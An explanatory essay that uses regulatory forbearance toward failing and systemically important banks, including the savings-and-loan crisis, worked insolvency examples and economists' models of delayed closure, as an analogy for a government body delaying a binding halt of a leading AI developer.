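# Regulatory forbearance toward systemically important banks as an analogy for AI oversight

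## What is regulatory forbearance, and what would its counterpart in AI oversight be?

Regulatory forbearance is a supervisor's decision not to use, or to delay using, a power when its own rules or findings call for it. The term is used mainly in banking, where a supervisor is the public body that examines individual banks and can order them to change their conduct or close. A regulator also writes the rules. American supervisors have more than once known that an institution was failing, had the authority to close it, and left it open for months or years. If a government gave an agency the power to stop a leading AI developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models, that agency might one day be in a similar position.

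### Capital, insolvency and deposits

Suppose a bank has loans and other assets worth 105 and owes its depositors 100. The difference of 5 is its capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before they reach anyone else. The capital ratio is capital divided by assets, here 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. If some borrowers default and the assets fall to 95, the bank still owes 100, so its capital is minus 5 and it is insolvent, meaning it owes more than its assets are worth. Even a 5 percent loss on the assets would have made it insolvent.

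Insolvency differs from a shortage of cash. A bank with assets of 105 and debts of 100 is solvent, but if it holds only 3 in cash and the rest in thirty-year mortgages, it cannot pay out 10 tomorrow. An insolvent bank, with assets of 95 and debts of 100, can go on meeting withdrawals for years as long as new deposits keep arriving.

Without insurance, depositors would put a stop to this. If the holders of 50 withdraw early and in full, the bank has 45 left for the other 50, who get 90 cents on the dollar where an equal split would have given everyone 95. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw first, which causes a run. Deposit insurance removes that reason. When a public fund guarantees the whole 100, depositors get the same amount whether the bank closes today or in three years, and the fund covers the missing 5. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, a study of US bank examinations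 between 2000 and 2023, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) point out that this protection from runs can let insolvent banks operate for longer than they should. Sudden deposit outflows very rarely came before a closure in their data, so somebody in government usually had to decide to close the bank. Silicon Valley Bank, whose uninsured depositors fled in March 2023, was an exception.

The supervisor relies on figures the bank reports. If the bank carries its bad loans at their old value, its books still show assets of 105 and capital of 5. Examiners can make it write the loans down, and Correia and colleagues found that banks became much more likely to revise their financial statements right after an examination. Such revisions explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capitalization over its last five years. In a revised summary of the work, they describe closures as decisions based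 on hard information about capital, but add that supervision produces part of that information. A supervisor that does not press for write-downs may never see the capital figure that would require it to act.

### What a supervisor can do

Three federal agencies do most of the bank supervision in the United States. They are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. Their mildest measure is an "observation", which examiners use to note a small shortcoming, as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* explains. If a deficiency threatens the bank's soundness, examiners issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written direction to management and the board, with a more urgent version for problems that cannot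 wait. If the deficiency is serious enough, the supervisor can lower the bank's rating, which is also confidential, or begin an enforcement action.

*Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, a joint rule from the OCC (2026) and the FDIC, lists the legal tools regulators can use against a bank, including cease-and-desist orders, daily fines and the withdrawal of deposit insurance. Closure is the last resort. The authority that closes a bank normally appoints the FDIC as receiver to carry out the resolution, which is the orderly winding-up, sale or restructuring of the failed bank. Most often, another bank takes over all the deposits.

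Nearly all of these steps require judgment. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) argue that supervision consists of discretion, with supervisors repeatedly making policy, mostly in secret, within rules that are deliberately broad and vague. They reject the Federal Reserve's description of regulation as the rules and supervision as the work of making sure that banks comply with them. If they are right, some forbearance is inherent in supervision, and outsiders will struggle to tell patience from neglect because the public cannot see the lower steps at all.

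### Systemic importance and contagion

A systemically important bank is one whose failure could seriously damage the rest of the financial system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, first named such banks in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The November 2026 list has 29 banks, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The assessment is based on a bank's size, its connections to other institutions, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its business across borders. Banks on the list must hold extra capital, and those in higher groups must hold more. JPMorgan is the only bank in the highest group that has any members. Eight of the listed banks are American, and the Federal Reserve puts their combined assets at $16.7 trillion, close to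 half the assets of all the institutions it supervises.

The damage would spread by contagion, in which one institution's trouble reaches others through debts, falling prices or fear. Suppose a second bank, also with assets of 105 and deposits of 100, has lent 10 to the failed bank in the example. If the failed bank pays 95 cents on the dollar, the second bank loses 0.5 and survives. But if the failure leads to a hurried sale of loans, loans of that kind lose a tenth of their price, and the second bank holds nothing else, its assets fall to 94.5 and it too is insolvent. Even if prices hold, uninsured depositors who can't tell whether the second bank is in the same trouble may withdraw their money to be safe.

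The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* (1997) treats this last channel as the difficult one. Continental Illinois, one of the ten largest American banks, nearly collapsed in May 1984, and officials feared both for the smaller banks that kept deposits there and for other large banks that might face runs. A critic estimated in 1993 that most of the smaller banks would have lost relatively little if it had failed. It was less clear whether depositors elsewhere could have told a viable bank from a failing one, and according to the FDIC's history, that uncertainty will continue to make such decisions difficult.

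### What counts as forbearance

*Thrift Industry* (1987), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, defines forbearance most plainly, as giving a troubled thrift "more time to work out its problems rather than closing or merging it". Thrifts, or savings-and-loan associations, took deposits and lent mostly for mortgages. Edwards (2011), in *FDICIA v. Dodd-Frank*, defines forbearance in more legal terms, as the discretionary practice of not applying an existing rule to a firm it covers.

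Late closure is the form of forbearance that most easily fits both definitions. A bank close to insolvency asks for time to find new investors, and the supervisor decides how many weeks or months to allow. The FDIC's history treats this case-by-case patience as a normal part of handling problem banks, and distinguishes it sharply from the wholesale forbearance of the 1980s, when thrift regulators let many insolvent institutions stay open for long periods.

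Relaxed accounting has the same effect by changing the reported numbers. In the 1980s, US deposit insurers gave weak institutions promissory notes in exchange for "net worth certificates" on identical terms. No cash changed hands, according to *Other Resolution Alternatives*, a chapter of an FDIC handbook. If the insolvent bank in the example received a note for 9, its regulatory books would show assets of 104, deposits of 100 and capital of 4. Its capital ratio would be 3.8 percent, above the 3 percent minimum that thrifts then faced, even though its loans would be no better than before.

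The largest banks benefited from a less visible form of forbearance. After Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could no longer meet its interest payments, US officials did not require banks to set aside large reserves against their loans to developing countries. At the eight biggest lenders, those loans averaged more than twice their capital and reserves. The FDIC's history suggests that officials did not require the reserves because some of these banks might then have been deemed insolvent. The banks began to recognize massive losses in 1987, and none of the eight failed because of the loans.

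A supervisor can also keep a rule but announce that it will not enforce it. In February 1987 the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts, kept its 3 percent capital minimum but declared itself "unlikely to take administrative action" against thrifts that fell below it and met certain conditions. Or a supervisor can say nothing and fail to act on the problems it finds. At the Bank of New England, which grew fast between 1985 and 1989, OCC examiners repeatedly reported weak controls over lending. The OCC accepted management's assurances and took no enforcement action until 1989. The bank failed in January 1991.

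A strictly legal definition of forbearance fits relaxed accounting poorly, because a bank that meets a loosened rule has broken no rule. According to a 1991 Congressional Budget Office memorandum that Edwards quotes, thrift regulators violated no statute but read the statutes as liberally as they could, and so avoided closing insolvent institutions. It therefore helps to define forbearance by a supervisor's findings as well as its rules. The definition also matters for the OCC and FDIC rule in force since November 2, 2026, which steers examiners toward material financial risks and away from faults in policies, process and documentation. Supporters expect better-targeted supervision. Critics replied that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, which the agencies deny. Either way, an examiner who passes over a fault the rule no longer covers is not forbearing in Edwards's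 sense.

Forbearance is not always a mistake. Correia and colleagues allow that some temporary forbearance can be the best policy when it keeps credit flowing in a crisis. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* links the practice to costlier crises, but warns that supervisors too eager to close weak banks could cause an avoidable collapse.

A bailout, unlike forbearance, gives public money or a public guarantee to a firm or its creditors. If a government puts 10 into the insolvent bank, the bank's assets return to 105 and taxpayers are immediately 10 poorer. Forbearance costs nothing at first, which is much of its appeal, but it may cost money later. It can also lead to a bailout. Some of the officials involved with Continental Illinois later indicated that supervisors had been reluctant to oppose its board while the bank was profitable, and in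 1984 it needed a $4.5 billion rescue.

A supervisor also isn't forbearing if it has no power to act. In the 1980s the OCC could close a national bank only when the bank was insolvent, so it couldn't close one that had a little capital left. This example is not clear-cut, because the OCC itself had defined insolvency as the exhaustion of capital and loan-loss reserves. By 1987 the thrift regulators had the legal authority to close institutions, but their insurance fund didn't have the money to pay for the closures. The GAO still called the result forbearance, though it added that forbearance might have become a necessity rather than a choice.

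### The counterpart in AI oversight

In AI oversight, forbearance would mean that a regulator delays halting a leading developer even though it has the legal power to do so and evidence that justifies a halt under its own standards. The evidence might be a failed safety test, a serious incident or a broken commitment. Each form of bank forbearance has a plausible equivalent in AI. The regulator could ask for another round of tests before deciding, raise a danger threshold after a model has crossed it, exempt one developer from a required evaluation, or order a repair and never check that the developer made it.

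Forbearance differs from lacking the power to act, and the difference matters here. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, to evaluate models before release. The center could not block deployment, and a developer could proceed if the evaluation missed its deadline. If the center found a model dangerous and the developer released it anyway, the problem would be a gap in the law, not forbearance by the center.

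"Halt" here means a binding order, so a company's voluntary pause does not count. Such orders can stop very different things.

| Order | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to a training run | The making of one new model | Existing services, research, other training runs |
| Halt to a release | The sale or publication of a finished model | Use of that model inside the company |
| Halt to a deployed model | A service that customers already use | The company's other models and its research |
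| Halt to development work | All work on new models across the company | Existing services, if the order spares them |

A halt to a training run is probably the easiest to reverse, because a developer can save the half-trained model and resume later. Nobody outside the company loses a service. A halt to a release disappoints customers but takes away nothing they already have. The developer can still use the model in its own research, and that exception is significant. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was the main reason for a drastic acceleration since the summer.

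Withdrawing a deployed model comes closer to closing a bank, since other people's businesses may depend on it. Withdrawal may also come too late if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a copy. The widest order, to stop all development work, would threaten the company's revenue and perhaps its survival. It would still differ from closing a bank, because the owners would keep the firm and no receiver would sell it.

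How much harm a halt would do to outsiders depends on something like systemic importance. *Systemically Important Technology*, an article in the Texas Law Review, proposes that regulators apply the test for systemic importance used in finance to technology companies, looking at their size, connections and how easily others could replace them. Size alone is a poor guide, as the article's example of Zoom shows. The company had about 4,400 employees at the start of 2021, while a large part of business and schooling ran on its video-calling software.

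People in the AI industry already draw on the banking comparison. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, and cites the supervisors who work alongside bank employees as a precedent. Such evaluators can supply evidence, as the OCC's examiners at the Bank of New England did for years, but the decision to halt would still rest with whoever holds that power.

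## Why would a supervisor keep open a bank it knows is failing?

Economists explain the delay in two ways. Closing the bank may do so much damage elsewhere that the public is better off waiting. Or waiting may suit the officials who decide, even though it leaves the public worse off. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation applies, because officials will point to the harm a closure would do in both cases. A numerical example helps to separate them.

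The insolvent bank described earlier has assets of 95 and insured deposits of 100. If the supervisor closes it now, the insurer pays 5 and the owners get nothing. If the supervisor leaves it open, the managers might put money into a speculative venture with a 30% chance of raising the bank's assets to 110 and a 70% chance of cutting them to 70.

| | Close now | Open, venture succeeds (0.3) | Open, venture fails (0.7) | Open, on average |
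|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets | 95 | 110 | 70 | 82 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Insurer loses | 5 | 0 | 30 | 21 |

The venture is a bad one, since on average it turns assets of 95 into assets of 82. The owners still want it because they expect to get 3 instead of 0, while the insurer expects to lose 21 instead of 5. Economists call it gambling for resurrection when the owners of a failing firm take risks, keeping the gains and leaving the losses to others. Owners of a healthy bank would turn down the same venture. If their bank had assets of 130 and deposits of 100, they would have 30 at stake, and a venture that adds 15 or takes away 25 at the same odds would leave them with 17 on average.

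So far the supervisor has every reason to close the bank. Now suppose a closure also does harm of size C to the rest of the economy through contagion, whether it comes now or later. Closing now costs the public 5 + C. Waiting costs 30 + C with probability 0.7, and nothing otherwise. Waiting is better only if

5 + C > 0.7 × (30 + C),

which simplifies to 0.3C > 16, so C must exceed about 53. In other words, waiting buys a 30 percent chance of escaping the contagion at a price of 16, and the contagion has to cost more than half the bank's deposits before that is worth paying. The threshold falls to about 43 if the owners' expected gain of 3 counts as a benefit to society.

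### Blame and short tenure

The official who decides whether to close a bank is often an appointee who will hold the post for a few years. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, argued that such officials want to seem in control of what they are responsible for, and that many hope for a better job afterwards. Closing a bank forces them to announce a loss at once, but if they wait, the loss may come to light under somebody else. Kane described their aim as a clean getaway, and thought it led them to relax capital requirements just when the insurance fund most needed them. The law gave them room to delay. American officials looked mainly at whether a bank could pay its debts as they fell due, and a loan from a Federal Reserve Bank or a Federal Home Loan Bank could nearly always keep it paying.

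Kane's main case was Home State Savings Bank, the largest thrift insured by the Ohio Deposit Guarantee Fund. In 1980 state examiners found that it was heavily exposed to a securities dealer, E.S.M. The losses were still small, and the examiners recommended strong and immediate action. Successive heads of the state's savings-and-loan division chose to wait. They negotiated non-binding supervisory agreements, which the managers ignored, and kept approving new branches, while the insurance fund approved every dividend. Eventually the problem became "as hard to handle as a box of unstable explosives". By the time Home State closed in March 1985, its dealings with E.S.M. had cost it $145 million, and its losses exceeded the entire insurance fund. Its shares had kept some value for years, which Kane attributed to the managers' ability to stop officials from closing it. The owners' 3 in the example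 arises for the same reason.

A similar fund in Maryland collapsed two months later. Kane chose to study both funds because they had failed, and he acknowledged that state funds in Pennsylvania and North Carolina had adjusted successfully, so bad incentives alone do not determine the outcome. Members of Congress also had short horizons. In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, Kane (1987) had already blamed Congress along with the federal thrift insurer, because Congress would not give the insurer the staff and money to deal with the insolvencies it faced.

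In this example, the official's tenure can strongly affect the decision. Let q be the chance that the official is still in office when the venture's result comes out, and suppose the official cares only about losses that appear while in office. Closing now still costs 5 + C, which appears immediately. Waiting has an expected cost to the official of only q × 0.7 × (30 + C).

| Chance of still being in office (q) | The official waits if C exceeds |
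|---|---|
| 1 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| below 0.24 | 0 |

An official with a 50% chance of leaving delays closing the bank once C, the harm a closure would cause outside the bank, exceeds about 8. The public would still want the bank closed at any C up to 53. An official who is almost certain to leave delays even if C is zero.

The assumption is harsh, since some officials do care what happens after they leave, and an inquiry can still embarrass them. But it explains why Kane (2002), in *Using Deferred Compensation to Strengthen the Ethics of Financial Regulation*, later proposed a fund of deferred compensation that top regulators could forfeit if their long-run performance was poor. This would in effect push q back toward 1. He suggested trying it first on the heads of deposit insurance agencies, because private markets exist for similar guarantees and outsiders could therefore measure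 the agencies' performance fairly accurately.

### A reputation for competence

Even an official with a job for life could want to delay closing a failing bank. In *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), Boot and Thakor model a regulator who wants to seem good at monitoring banks. A bank chooses how much risk to take, and the regulator may catch a bad choice and order a change. Later the regulator sees how much capital the bank has left and decides whether to close it before it takes another risk. Closing the bank suggests to outsiders that the regulator missed a bad choice earlier. The regulator therefore closes banks later than it should, which leads banks to take more risk from the start.

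Suppose the supervisor in the example would suffer embarrassment worth B on the day the bank closes. The formula then adds B to C, and the supervisor waits if the sum exceeds about 53. If C is 20, the public would want the bank closed, but a supervisor whose B is 40 would leave it open. That supervisor could truthfully say that closing the bank would cause contagion. Because the formula adds B and C, an observer cannot tell from the delay alone which of them was decisive.

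### When one closure discredits all supervision

A supervisor may keep a failing bank open because closing it could damage the supervisor's reputation, which other banks depend on. Morrison and White (2013) model this in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, and they deliberately leave out selfish motives. Their regulator wants only to maximize the economy's total output. Depositors in the model have no insurance and cannot judge banks themselves, so they rely on the regulator to license sound ones, but nobody knows for certain how good the regulator is at this. When it closes a bank, depositors learn that it had licensed an unsound one. They may then withdraw from a second bank, even if that bank has lent nothing to the first and holds no similar assets.

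Suppose a good regulator picks sound banks 80 percent of the time and a bad one 50 percent, and depositors think there is a 60 percent chance that theirs is good. If good and bad regulators are equally able to spot an unsound bank later, closing a bank lowers depositors' estimate to 37.5 percent. An ordinary failure does less damage to the regulator's reputation, because sound banks also fail through bad luck. If sound banks fail 10 percent of the time and unsound ones 70 percent, and depositors expect the regulator to leave unsound banks open, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 45 percent. If depositors keep their money in banks as long as the estimate stays above 40 percent, closing the first bank brings down the second, but leaving it open does not, even if it later fails.

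This changes the threshold in the worked example. Morrison and White count the owners' gains, so they calculate a net loss of 13 from the gamble. If a later failure would leave other banks unharmed, waiting is worthwhile once C exceeds 13. When the regulator's reputation is weaker, a later failure would set off the same contagion as a closure, so C must exceed 43 for waiting to be worthwhile. Morrison and White describe a regulator who waits in those circumstances as gambling for resurrection too, because the whole banking system now depends on whether one bad bank's gamble succeeds.

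The model also implies that supervisors will treat some banks more gently than others. If a regulator watches large banks more closely, the failure of one reflects worse on the regulator. The same applies to a bank it has supervised for decades, which Morrison and White call "too old to fail". Supervisors are likely to be tougher on new and foreign banks.

The evidence for this channel is mostly interpretation. Morrison and White cite a study that found a greater risk of contagion among American banks than European ones, even though European banks typically owed each other more. They suggest that Europe's separate national regulators might be the reason, but the two continents also differed in many other ways. They also say that their model cannot explain the rescue of Continental Illinois, which they attribute to fears about interbank lending.

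### Too many to fail

C also depends on how many other banks are in trouble. A supervisor can often find a buyer for one failing bank. But if ten banks have made the same bad loans, the likely buyers are failing too, and each closure puts more of those loans up for sale. Suppose C is 10 when the bank in the example is in trouble alone and 60 when nine others are too. A supervisor acting purely in the public interest closes the bank in the first case and leaves it open in the second. The reluctance to close one bank when many are in the same trouble is called "too many to fail."

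Each of those decisions is reasonable on its own, but bankers can predict them. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) worked out that when the government decides whether to bail out failed banks, banks gain from taking similar risks, because they are more likely to be rescued if they fail together. The same logic applies to forbearance. The owners in the example get 0 if their bank gets into trouble alone and expect 3 if other banks are in trouble too. They might therefore give up some profit in good times to make the same loans as everyone else, even if none of the banks is large.

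Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2020), in *Bank capital forbearance and serial gambling*, showed how banks can take two gambles that each make the other more attractive, especially where the supervisor is weak or the government is short of money. Banks first choose risks that match those of other banks. When those risks cause losses, they refuse to raise new capital because they expect the supervisor to be overwhelmed.

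Perotti and Suarez had described an opposing incentive in 2002. If supervisors let surviving banks take over failed ones, a bank profits from being sound when its rivals fail, so it has a reason to avoid the risks they take. This incentive works only while enough sound banks survive to buy the failed ones.

### A threat that banks do not believe

A supervisor need not close the bank if its owners put in more money, but owners rarely want to. To protect the insurer even if the venture fails, the owners in the example would have to add 30. They would get the 30 back if the venture succeeded and lose it if it failed, so the injection would cost them 21 on average, the same amount the insurer would save. The owners would not pay 21 to keep a stake worth 3. But owners of a less damaged bank might pay if they were convinced that they would otherwise lose control of it.

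In *Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game* (2022), a revised version of their 2020 paper, Martynova, Perotti and Suarez studied when the threat of intervention would persuade a bank's owners to raise capital. In a simplified version of their model, 100 banks are short of capital. Raising it privately costs each bank's owners 4. Owners who refuse lose 10 if the supervisor forces a public recapitalization, because they also lose control, and nothing if it does not act. Complying is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of intervention is at least 40 percent.

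Suppose each intervention harms the supervisor by 12 units, counting money, political trouble and embarrassment. Leaving weak banks alone puts the financial system at risk. The first weak bank adds 1 unit of expected damage, the second adds 2, and so on. The supervisor therefore intervenes only until 12 weak banks remain.

With a 40 percent chance of intervention and 12 weak banks left alone, 20 banks must have refused, and the supervisor intervenes in 8 of them. The other 80 comply. If the cost of an intervention doubles to 24, the supervisor stops when 24 weak banks remain, so 40 must have refused and it intervenes in 16. Martynova and colleagues found the same paradox in their full model, where a supervisor that finds intervention more costly intervenes more often and still leaves more weak banks alone.

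If the supervisor could commit to acting against every bank that refused, all 100 would comply and it would never have to act. But this promise is not credible, because the banks know that when only a few of them have refused, the supervisor loses more than it gains by acting against them.

Limited capacity can make the problem much worse. Suppose the supervisor has the staff and money for at most 20 interventions. If 80 banks comply, it needs only 8, so its threat to intervene is credible. But if every bank refuses, each faces only a 20 percent chance of intervention and is better off refusing. Either outcome can persist, depending on what bankers expect one another to do. If the supervisor can manage fewer than 8 interventions, only general refusal is stable. Martynova and colleagues call this "too many to resolve".

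They also found that a supervisor can get better results by threatening fewer banks. In the simplified example, it could announce that it will pursue only 88 of the 100. The 12 exempt banks would refuse. If one of the 88 also refused, it would be the thirteenth weak bank, and intervention would be worthwhile. All 88 therefore comply, and the supervisor never has to intervene. But it must openly tolerate 12 weak banks. In a general crisis this may not be possible, because the public can see that those banks are in trouble and singling out the others might be unlawful.

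Martynova and colleagues cite findings that fit their theory, including evidence that tougher supervisors get better results from the banks they oversee, but they add that no existing study formally tests the theory. Theory cannot show how much each of these motives mattered in practice.

### When waiting is the better choice

Morrison and White's case for delay holds only if the regulator's reputation is middling. A highly trusted regulator can close the bank without frightening depositors elsewhere, and a very poor one licenses such bad banks that the system is not worth saving. The delay must also be secret, because depositors lose confidence as soon as they learn that the regulator licensed an unsound bank, whether or not it then closes the bank. For the low threshold of 13 to apply, a closure must also hurt the regulator's reputation more than a later failure would, which happens when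 good and bad regulators are about equally able to find trouble. If good regulators are much better at finding it, a closure is partly a sign of skill and hurts the regulator's reputation less than a failure.

The Bank of England lent secretly to National Westminster Bank in 1973, during a crisis among smaller British lenders. According to Morrison and White, the crisis passed, the bank's profits recovered, and only a few insiders ever knew how serious its difficulties had been. Other rescues may also have worked without becoming public. If so, the public record makes delaying closure look worse than it is, because failed rescues do become known.

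Kane would have objected to the secrecy, because he believed officials cover up losses to protect their careers. He wanted laws to punish officials who did not promptly disclose signs of their own poor performance. Morrison and White defend secrecy for a regulator who has no such interest, but it would protect a self-interested one equally well. They do accept that depositors who expect secret forbearance are less willing to put money in banks, so a regulator with a weak reputation does better if the law forces it to be open. They also suggest that one agency could license and examine banks while another closed them, since the second agency would have no licensing mistakes of its own to hide.

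The threshold of 53 applies only if closing the bank later would do as much harm as closing it now. If the supervisor uses the delay to find buyers and strengthen other banks, so that a later closure would do half as much harm, waiting is the better choice once C exceeds about 25. But if the bank keeps growing and borrowing from others, a later closure might do one and a half times as much harm. Waiting would then be the worse choice however large C is, because a 70 percent chance of 1.5C is already worse than a certain C. The officials who have to estimate these numbers may also have reasons to exaggerate the harm of closing now, and an AI regulator would have even less evidence.

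The supervisor can also try to stop the gamble. If the bank in the example held on to its assets of 95, delay would not increase the insurer's loss of 5. Kane argued that an insurer should at least get something in return for forbearance, such as warrants, which are rights to buy the bank's shares at a set price. If warrants gave the insurer most of the gains from a successful venture, the owners would have much less reason to take the risk.

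Schilling (2017), in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, makes a case for patience when depositors are not fully insured. Schilling studied a regulator who watches withdrawals from a bank and freezes the remaining deposits once withdrawals reach a certain level. If the freeze comes after 30 percent of deposits have gone, a nervous depositor has a little time to see what happens. If it comes after 10 percent, depositors have more reason to leave at the first bad news, because only the first tenth of deposits get out. Schilling found that depositors run more often when the regulator tolerates fewer withdrawals, so a supervisor known to step in early can bring on the run it hoped to prevent. The result does not apply to the bank in the worked example, whose depositors are fully insured. It is also less clear that it applies to a supervisor who acts on confidential examination findings,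 since depositors cannot see how close those findings are to a limit.

Shapiro and Skeie (2015) consider a regulator that can put public money into weak banks, when outsiders don't know how easily it can afford to do so. Depositors may run if they doubt that the money will come, but banks take more risk if they are sure of it. A regulator that could easily afford to help may therefore leave a bad bank open without new capital, to convince other banks that they cannot count on a rescue.

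The case for delay is weakest where supervision is weak. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* argues that regulators in developing countries should have less freedom to forbear, because financial systems there tend to have worse information, less interdependence and greater agency problems, with officials more likely to serve interests other than the public's. In the worked example, supervisors would know less about the bank's assets and its chances of recovery, C would probably be smaller, and officials would be more likely to wait when closing the bank would be better for the public.

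## What happened in the savings-and-loan crisis?

In 1980 about 4,000 federally insured thrifts held $604 billion in assets, mostly long-term, fixed-rate home mortgages. They funded these loans with savings that depositors could withdraw at short notice. For example, a thrift with $105 in mortgages earning 8 percent and $100 in deposits costing 6 percent would receive $8.40 a year and pay out $6. If savers began to demand 11 percent, it would pay out $11 and lose $2.60 a year. That would use up its $5 of capital in less than two years, even if every borrower paid on time.

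Interest rates rose by more than that. The rate on three-month Treasury bills went from 6.49 percent in January 1980 to 16.30 percent in May 1981, according to Thomson's *The Cost of Buying Time* (1993). Thrifts as a group lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Their mortgages also lost value, because newer loans paid much more. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter of its history of the decade, gives the example of a $100,000 loan at 8 percent that might have been worth only $80,000. At that discount, the thrift above has assets worth 84 against deposits of 100, though its books still show capital of 5.

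By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent even at book value, excluding goodwill and other intangible assets. They held $220 billion in assets, nearly a third of the industry's total. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, which insured thrift deposits, had $6.3 billion in reserves.

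### Looser capital rules and accounting

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated the thrifts and controlled their insurance fund. It responded to the losses by lowering capital requirements. According to the FDIC, it cut the minimum from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. New thrifts could build up to the minimum over twenty years, so their first-year requirement was a twentieth of 3 percent, or 0.15 percent. An investor with $2 million could therefore start a thrift and have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of that year.

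The Bank Board also changed what counted as capital. It let thrifts that sold mortgages at a loss spread the loss over ten years and carry the unrecognized part as an asset. From late 1982, thrifts could also count a rise in the market value of their own premises as capital.

The new rule on goodwill had the largest effect. Suppose a healthy thrift takes over a failing one with loans worth 80 and deposits of 100. The buyer records the missing 20 as an asset called goodwill and writes it off gradually. But the borrowers still owe 100, so the buyer also records the 20 markdown on the loans as income over their remaining life, usually about ten years. Until 1982 the buyer had to write off the goodwill over the same ten years, so with equal installments, 2 of expense canceled 2 of income each year. In July 1982 the Bank Board began to allow forty years, which cut the yearly expense to 0.5. The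 buyer could then report a profit of 1.5 a year for a decade just for having acquired an insolvent thrift, with the matching losses spread over the next thirty years. Thrifts' goodwill rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up two-thirds of their regulatory capital.

The Bank Board wanted healthy thrifts to absorb failing ones without the insurance fund having to cover the whole shortfall. But the Board also limited itself with these accounting rules, because it could not act until a thrift was insolvent under them. At the end of 1984, only 71 thrifts were insolvent by that measure, compared with 695 if intangible assets are excluded.

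### Growth

Congress gave thrifts new powers in 1980 and 1982, letting them lend more to property developers, up to the full appraised value of a project. It also raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Some states went further, including California, which let its state-chartered thrifts invest in real estate without limit from January 1983. The Bank Board also dropped a rule that a shareholder-owned federal thrift must have at least 400 shareholders, so a single developer could own one.

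Thrift assets grew by 56 percent in the three years to the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as those of banks. Thrifts were drawn to lending to developers partly because of how they could account for the loans. If a builder wanted $1 million for two years at 12 percent interest with a 4 percent fee, the thrift could lend $1.28 million and pay itself the interest and the fee out of the loan. The thrift could report the fee as income at once, and the builder could not miss a payment during the two years because none was due. A thrift that kept growing could use fees on new loans to hide losses on old ones. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, and failed in March 1984.

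Many of these thrifts were gambling for resurrection, but not all the risk-takers owned failing firms. Regulators chartered nearly 500 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986, and their owners included developers and dentists. Fraud got most of the press coverage, but Thomson attributes only about 10 percent of the cost of dealing with failed thrifts to it.

The Bank Board was badly equipped to supervise this. In 1984 it paid its examiners an average of $24,775, while the FDIC paid $32,505. It generally had only five enforcement lawyers, and until 1987 its examiners had no authority to make a thrift promptly set aside money for bad loans. The FDIC history gives these year-end figures, with insolvency again measured without intangible assets.

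| Year | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets ($ billion) | Insurance fund's reserves ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 1982 | 415 | 220.0 | 6.3 |
| 1984 | 695 | 360.2 | 5.6 |
| 1985 | 705 | 358.3 | 4.6 |
| 1986 | 672 | 343.1 | −6.3 |
| 1987 | 672 | 353.8 | −13.7 |
| 1988 | 508 | 297.3 | −75.0 |

In late 1984 the Bank Board began restricting thrifts' growth and tightening its accounting rules, and the industry's growth slowed by about half in 1985. These measures could not undo the losses on loans that thrifts had already made. In August 1989 Congress abolished both the Bank Board and its insurance fund and provided $50 billion to close insolvent thrifts. Two years later it passed a law against delaying such closures.

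### What the crisis cost

Between 1986 and 1995 the authorities closed or otherwise resolved 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion in assets. The FDIC history puts the final cost at just over $160 billion, including $132 billion from taxpayers. Econlib, using the FDIC's accounts for the end of 2004, gives later figures of $124 billion from taxpayers and about $30 billion from healthy thrifts and banks.

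Delay may not explain the whole difference between these totals and the $25 billion that the commission estimated closure would have cost in 1983. The commission reached that figure by assuming that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent. Thomson cites an estimate by Kane that the cleanup would already have cost $100 billion in 1982. If Kane was right, much of the final cost predated most of the growth, though falling interest rates later reduced that part of it.

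Other economists tried to measure the cost of delay directly. Bartholomew studied 1,130 thrifts that had closed since 1980 or were about to, and found that delay had added $66 billion in 1990 dollars to the cost. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab*, point out that this sample leaves out the thrifts that recovered because regulators gave them time. DeGennaro and Thomson avoided the problem by following 952 thrifts that had been short of capital at the end of 1979, whether or not they later recovered. The delayed closures in that group cost more than twice what resolving all 952 in 1980 would have cost.

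Benston and Carhill disagreed, concluding from thrifts' financial reports from 1985 to 1989 that forbearance had benefited taxpayers because many troubled thrifts chose not to take excessive risks. Kane and Yu used the same reports to estimate market values and found that the cost of delay rose on average over those years, though not every year.

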